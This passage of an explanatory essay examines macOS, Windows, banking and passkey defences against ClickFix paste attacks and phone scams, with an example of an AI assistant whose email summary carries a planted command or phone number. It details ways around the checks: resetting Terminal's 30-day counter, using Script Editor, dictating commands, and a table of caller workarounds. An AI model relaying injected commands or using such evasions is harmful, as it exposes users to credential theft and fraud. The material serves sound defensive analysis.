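Apple also doesn't show the warning during the first 24 hours after someone sets up a Mac. A summary of outside researchers' findings in acodega's *macOS Tahoe 26.4* counts 74 listed apps and adds another exception, which is that the warning never comes back once a user has clicked "Paste Anyway".

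The warning ignores what the text says, so pasting "hello world" from a browser can trigger it. Although this seems crude, a rule based on content would struggle, as a reply filter does, to tell a malicious installer from a real one. For someone who almost never opens Terminal, pasting text from a web page into it is unusual enough to justify a warning.

Command blocking in macOS examines what a command does. When someone pastes text into any terminal app, including third-party apps, the malware scanner XProtect monitors the processes that start as a result. It compares the web addresses they contact with Apple's list of dangerous sites. If a process uses a known malicious source, XProtect stops it and notifies the user. It can also stop processes that behave like known malware.

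This gives the operating system an advantage over a filter on the assistant's reply. In the Huntress case, a reply filter would have had to decode the web address in the command. The download tool needs the real address to fetch anything, and XProtect can check it at that moment.

| Protection | Where it applies | What it examines | Whether the user can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste warning | Apple's Terminal, for people who rarely use it | The app the text came from | Yes, with "Paste Anyway" |
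| Command blocking | Any terminal app | Addresses contacted and behavior of the processes | Apple offers only a way to report a wrongly listed site |
| Script scanning | Every script in Apple's AppleScript system | Matches with known malicious scripts | Yes, for many saved files, but not for scripts run directly from memory |

The override column draws partly on Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, a help page that names chat agents among the sources of dangerous commands. The security guide's examples of listed apps don't include assistants' desktop apps, so it is unclear whether a command copied from one would trigger the paste warning. A command copied from an assistant in a browser can trigger it. In Tom's Guide's *I put Apple’s new macOS ClickFix warnings to the test*, the warning appeared when the tester pasted a harmless command that Gemini had written.

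### What the paste event records

BlockBlock, a free Mac security tool, checked pastes before Apple did. Wardle (2026), in *ClickFix*, describes the protection, which was added in February. When the user presses the keyboard shortcut for paste in one of five terminal apps, BlockBlock pauses the app and shows the user the text. If the user clicks "Block", it empties the clipboard. It misses pastes made with the mouse, because macOS gave outside developers no reliable way to detect every paste.

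Apple then gave its own malware scanner, XProtect, a way to check text when a user pastes it. Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, ran XProtect's background program in a debugger and found that macOS now sends it a request for approval at each paste. The request includes the source app, the destination app and the text itself. In one test, it identified Safari as the source and Terminal as the destination, and contained all 90 bytes of a simulated ClickFix command.

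A program that receives this request can make a decision of the form

d(source app, destination app, text) → allow or deny

before the text arrives. If Maya copies a command from a reply, the operating system therefore gets a structured request, much like a tool call, that it can refuse.

The source in that request is the program, though, not whoever wrote the command. If Maya uses Safari, the source is Safari whether the command was on a software company's real website, on a fraudster's page or in an assistant's reply because planted text put it there. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and Apple has one that identifies only the app.

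### Measured against the reference monitor

Apple's design does fairly well on Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the monitor. Wardle could debug the program only after turning off System Integrity Protection, which keeps even administrators from altering core parts of macOS. Turning it off requires a restart into a special recovery mode, which a pasted command can't do on its own. The paste warning is much less protected from the user, who can turn it off permanently with one click while following a scammer's instructions.

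The design does not meet the requirement to check every access. On April 8, two weeks after the release, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described an attack that needed no paste. A fake Apple page about freeing disk space had an "Execute" button. When the visitor clicked it and let the browser open Script Editor, another Apple app, the app opened a window with the attackers' script already in it, ready to run. The script fetched a version of Atomic Stealer, the malware in the Huntress case. Recent versions of macOS added a prompt before the script could run. Script scanning also covers Script Editor, but it stops only scripts that match known malware.

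A caller could also avoid both checks on pasted text by dictating a short command for the victim to type. Apple's warning, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning*, lists phone calls among the ways scammers deliver these instructions, but it can help only if the caller gets the victim to copy and paste the command.

The 30-day condition may leave a simpler gap. According to acodega, opening Terminal restarts the 30-day period even if the user then clicks "Don't Paste". If that is right, an attacker's page could tell people who see the warning to close Terminal and try again, and the next paste would go through without a warning.

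The paste warning easily meets the requirement that people can fully analyze the monitor, because it depends on a handful of yes-or-no conditions that outside researchers worked out within about a week. Command blocking is harder to verify because its results depend on a list of sites and a set of behavior patterns that Apple can change at any time. Outside security tools can't subscribe to the paste request, since Apple reserves it for programs with a private permission.

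### Who gets no warning

In *Saving us from ourselves?*, a blogger who uses Terminal regularly tested the new version as soon as it came out. The blogger put a command to download and run a file on a web page, copied it from Safari and pasted it into Terminal. No warning appeared, and the command deleted the test files as intended. Rossignol of MacRumors had also been unable to work out which commands triggered the warning. The blogger's recent use of Terminal is enough to explain the result, because recent use turns the warning off whatever the command contains.

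Developers are the largest group that Apple deliberately exempts from the warning. According to acodega, it doesn't appear if the Mac has Apple's command-line tools, Docker, Visual Studio Code or any of more than 30 other development apps. Developers paste commands all day and would soon ignore a warning that appeared each time. Wardle suggests, half-jokingly, that experienced Terminal users are unlikely to fall for ClickFix anyway.

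Evidence since then gives little support to that hope. Moonlock's *Mid-2026 macOS threat report* (2026) lists software developers and cryptocurrency owners as the main targets, partly because they are comfortable enough in Terminal to paste a command without reading it. A developer's Mac may also hold credentials for publishing software that thousands of other people install. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake Claude Code and Homebrew Ads Hand Mac Developers a Malware Command* (2026) reported on Google ads that led to fake installation pages for popular programming tools. Developers often install the real tools by pasting one line, so the request itself gave them no reason for suspicion.

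Developers still have command blocking, however often they use Terminal, but it works best against a source or behavior that Apple already knows. They lose the paste warning, which applies equally to new attacks because it doesn't depend on that knowledge.

### The closest equivalents on Windows

Windows Terminal has long shown a warning when someone pastes text containing a line break, which can make a command run before the user has looked at it. The warning depends on the text's format, not its source, so a single-line command doesn't trigger it. *Attack Techniques* (text/plain, 2024) adds that the warning protects only people who have some idea that they may be under attack.

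Many Windows scams use the Run box instead of a terminal, as CloudSEK's test page does. Microsoft's *Think before you ClickFix* (2025) suggests that companies disable the box for employees who don't need it. This is a stronger measure than a warning, which a persuaded employee can click through. It is practical for offices where few people use the box, but not for most home users.

Attackers have already adapted, much as they did on the Mac. SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection* reports that Microsoft warned of a campaign that told victims to open Windows Terminal directly. Disabling only the Run box would not have stopped this campaign.

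### Whether the checks reduce infections

Apple gives no figures on how many people see the paste warning or how many then click "Don't Paste". The public evidence that its protections work in practice is mostly anecdotal. For example, Chris (September 2026) reported in *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* that Apple's protections had blocked a malware command from a page behind a fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit.

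ClickFix remained common after the release. In June, *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company ReliaQuest had ranked it as the leading way to deliver malware. In September, *Macfinger ClickFix campaign* (Duncan, 2026) described legitimate websites that attackers had altered to show ClickFix instructions to Mac users. These reports show that the checks did not end the attacks, but they can't show how many infections the checks prevented.

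Apple's 30-day rule would allow a good test of whether the warning prevents infections. People who last opened Terminal 29 days ago are probably very similar to people who last opened it 31 days ago, but only the second group can get the warning. If both groups were infected at the same rate, the warning would be having little effect. The comparison would need records of pastes and infections from many Macs, which Apple is best placed to collect.

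The criminals may already have better data than the researchers on how often users follow the instructions. The page that Duncan examined reported visitors' actions to its operators, including when a user left without following the instructions. In the campaign against developers, the malware sent its operators a message labeled "event=pasted" when a command ran. Someone with both kinds of record could calculate the share of visitors who obey, which is close to u in the earlier formula for the number of victims.

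Duncan's records also show how little time there is for a later check. In one test infection, the computer requested the first script at 23:12:58 and began sending credentials to the attackers at 23:13:21, 23 seconds later. A security team that reviewed an alert five minutes after the paste would be too late to protect those credentials.

### Calls and payments

Telephone scams have no single moment, like pasting, when a check could catch the user's action. The "suspected spam" label that many phones put on incoming calls doesn't help Maya, because she places the call herself. A phone could warn her before it dials a number that other people have reported, but the attacker can keep changing numbers.

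Some newer checks respond to what the user does during the call. On recent Android phones, if someone is sharing their screen on a call with a number outside their contacts and opens a participating banking app, the phone shows a warning with a button to end the call. The user must wait 30 seconds to continue. The wait matters because the caller can explain away almost any text but has a harder time keeping someone frightened through half a minute of silence or questions. The check wouldn't affect Maya, who only reads out a code.

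Scammers who want control of the computer may send the victim a Remote Desktop file, which connects a Windows computer to another machine and can share the user's files with it. Help Net Security's *Windows is getting stronger RDP file protections to fight phishing attacks* describes an April 2026 change that makes Windows show a security prompt with the destination before each such connection. A caller can ask the victim to accept this prompt, as with the paste warning, or can choose a commercial remote-support program, which doesn't use these files.

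Banks can do more to intervene because they can hold the money. In Britain and the euro area, a bank can compare the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and show whether they match before the payment goes out. This works well against an altered invoice, where the payer expects a particular company and sees a different name. On a live call, the attacker can give the account holder's real name and invent a reason why the payer should use it. The check also doesn't apply to card payments, so it would not have stopped the false airline agent's charge to Marcia Hannon.

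British banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to about three extra business days. Unlike a warning, a hold works even if the victim fully believes the caller when sending the money, as long as they learn the truth before the hold ends. Hannon discovered the problem moments after the charge, but a victim who thinks the money is safe in a new account may not find out for weeks, so the bank would need to ask questions during the hold to uncover the fraud.

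### What a passkey can refuse

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores the public key, which doesn't need to be secret, and the user's phone or computer stores the private key.

1. The website sends a random challenge.
2. The browser adds the address of the page the user is really on.
3. The device looks for a passkey registered to that site. If it finds one, the user unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and it signs the challenge and the address.
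4. The website verifies the signature with the public key.

In simplified form, the device sends back

σ = Sign(k, H(site), H(challenge, page address))

where k is the private key and H is a function that turns its input into a short fingerprint. Suppose the attacker directs Maya to an excellent copy of her employer's login page at a slightly different address. Her device has no passkey for that address, so it produces no signature, however convinced Maya is. If the attacker copies a challenge from the real site to the fake one, the address is still wrong. She can't read the key aloud either, because she never sees it.

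A passkey is a much stronger check than one that relies on the user to notice something, because it leaves no password to paste. TechRadar's 2023 article *Windows 11 will now warn you when you copy and paste* describes a weaker check, a Windows preview feature that warns people who paste their Windows password into a website and recommends that they change it, but only if they have switched the feature on.

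A passkey protects only the sign-in, though, and a telephone scam can use other routes into the account. If Maya's company gives her a passkey but still accepts a texted code for password resets, the attacker can ignore the passkey and ask her for the code instead.

A caller can also use the genuine site. Many services let people sign in on a television or similar device by typing a short code into a web page on their phone or computer. The caller can start this process, give Maya the code and ask her to enter it on the real page. Her passkey works because the address is correct, and the caller's device gets access to her account. The service can reduce the risk by showing which device will get access and where it is, or by turning off this sign-in method for employees who don't need it.

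A passkey also doesn't help with an act that needs no new sign-in. If Maya runs a command that steals her browser cookies, the attacker may be able to use the session she has already opened. If she logs in to her bank and sends the attacker money herself, the passkey correctly confirms that she is the customer but doesn't stop the transfer.

### The Gemini email after the user calls

Figueroa did not describe what would happen after someone called the number in the Gemini warning, but a fraudster could use the call in several ways.

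| What the caller asks for | Check that could stop it | How the caller might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| The Gmail password, typed into a fake page | A passkey on an account that no longer accepts a password | Ask for a recovery code |
| A code sent by text | An account system that doesn't accept texted codes | Have the user enter the attacker's code on the real site |
| A command pasted from a web page | Apple's paste warning or command blocking | Tell the user to click "Paste Anyway", or dictate the command |
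| A Remote Desktop connection | The Windows prompt | Use another remote-support program |
| A transfer to a "safe" account | A payee-name check or a payment hold | Supply the matching name and a reason for urgency |
| A card number | The card issuer's fraud system | Keep the charge similar to the user's ordinary spending |

No check in the table prevents the call or stops the user from giving away information in conversation. If a check blocks one action, the caller can also ask for a different one. For example, if the user's passkey doesn't work on the fake page, the caller may say that this confirms the account is damaged and ask for a bank transfer. The bank has no record of the failed sign-in, so it judges the transfer without the best evidence that something is wrong.

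### What the assistant could pass on

An assistant's gateway often has information that these other systems need. If it tracks sources, it can detect when a command came from a stranger's email and the user never asked for one. When Maya presses the assistant's "Copy" button, the software could attach that information to the copied text. Terminal could then show a specific warning, such as "This command came from an email sent from outside your company".

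Such a mark could protect developers, whom Apple exempts because its warning can't distinguish one browser paste from another. With the mark, Terminal could let a developer's ordinary pastes through without a warning and stop only the command from the email.

According to a reader's comment in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026), Apple's Terminal has a private permission to check which app supplied pasted text. Wardle's reconstruction of the paste request contains no identified field for where that app got the text, although Wardle could not explain two of the request's values. Windows can record a little more about the source, because its clipboard format for web content has an optional field for the page's address. For a reply in a browser, that address would be the assistant's own, which would make a planted command look more trustworthy. No assistant seems to mark copied text as derived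 from untrusted content.

The mark would disappear if Maya typed the command, or if she pasted it into an app that dropped the mark and then copied it from there. As with source labels, marking too much would make the warnings routine. Terminal should never treat an unmarked command as safe, because an attacker's own page would leave the mark out. The mark could reveal to other apps what the user had been reading, so the operating system would have to limit which apps can read it.

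A telephone number is harder to mark. The assistant could attach a source to a number that the user taps to call, but Maya may dial it by hand on her own phone. Her employer could instead have the gateway notify the login page when it finds a suspicious warning in a summary. For the next hour, the login page would require a stronger check before anyone could reset Maya's password.

This use can tolerate far more false alarms than a filter that deletes text. In the earlier example, a general filter wrongly flagged 9,999 of a million summaries. If one in 1,000 of the people who received them happened to reset a password within the hour, the employer would inconvenience only

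9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10 people

while adding protection for the users behind all 95 planted summaries that the filter caught. The estimate assumes that a flagged summary and an honest reset have nothing to do with each other. In practice, a genuine notice about an expiring password may cause both. If one in 20 of the flagged users reset a password, the number would rise to about 500, which is still tolerable if the stronger check takes a minute or two.

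### Overrides and their cost

Apple lets users dismiss the paste warning because people own their computers and their money, and they often have good reasons to do something unusual. The warning mainly inconveniences occasional users who are following honest instructions, and they can dismiss it with one click. But that click also turns off the protection permanently, so someone who dismisses the warning to install a real printer driver gets no warning about malware a month later. BlockBlock's override is narrower, because approving a paste allows further pastes only in the same Terminal session.

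The value of an override depends on whether the attacker can still influence the user when it appears. An attacker who writes a web page can include instructions to click "Paste Anyway", but can't respond to questions they didn't expect. A caller can respond to whatever the user asks, so a waiting period or a second person is likely to work better against callers than another button. For example, Maya's employer could send every reset request to her manager for approval, though an employee locked out at midnight would have to wait for it.

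Stricter control has other drawbacks. Someone who turns off System Integrity Protection to modify their own Mac also loses Apple's command blocking. An outside tool can't fully replace it because Apple keeps the paste request private. A bank that holds a payment may delay a house purchase or money for a relative in trouble. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the harm is irreversible, as with stolen cryptocurrency, than when a card company can refund the charge.

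Assistants could also make the checks less disruptive by giving fewer commands. Howard Oakley argues in *Last Week on My Mac* (The Eclectic Light Company, 2026) that search engines and AI have taught Mac users to paste commands they can't understand, whereas older guides explained the menus. If assistants described the menu steps whenever those would work, most people would rarely need to paste into Terminal, and Apple could make the warning harder to dismiss without getting in their way.
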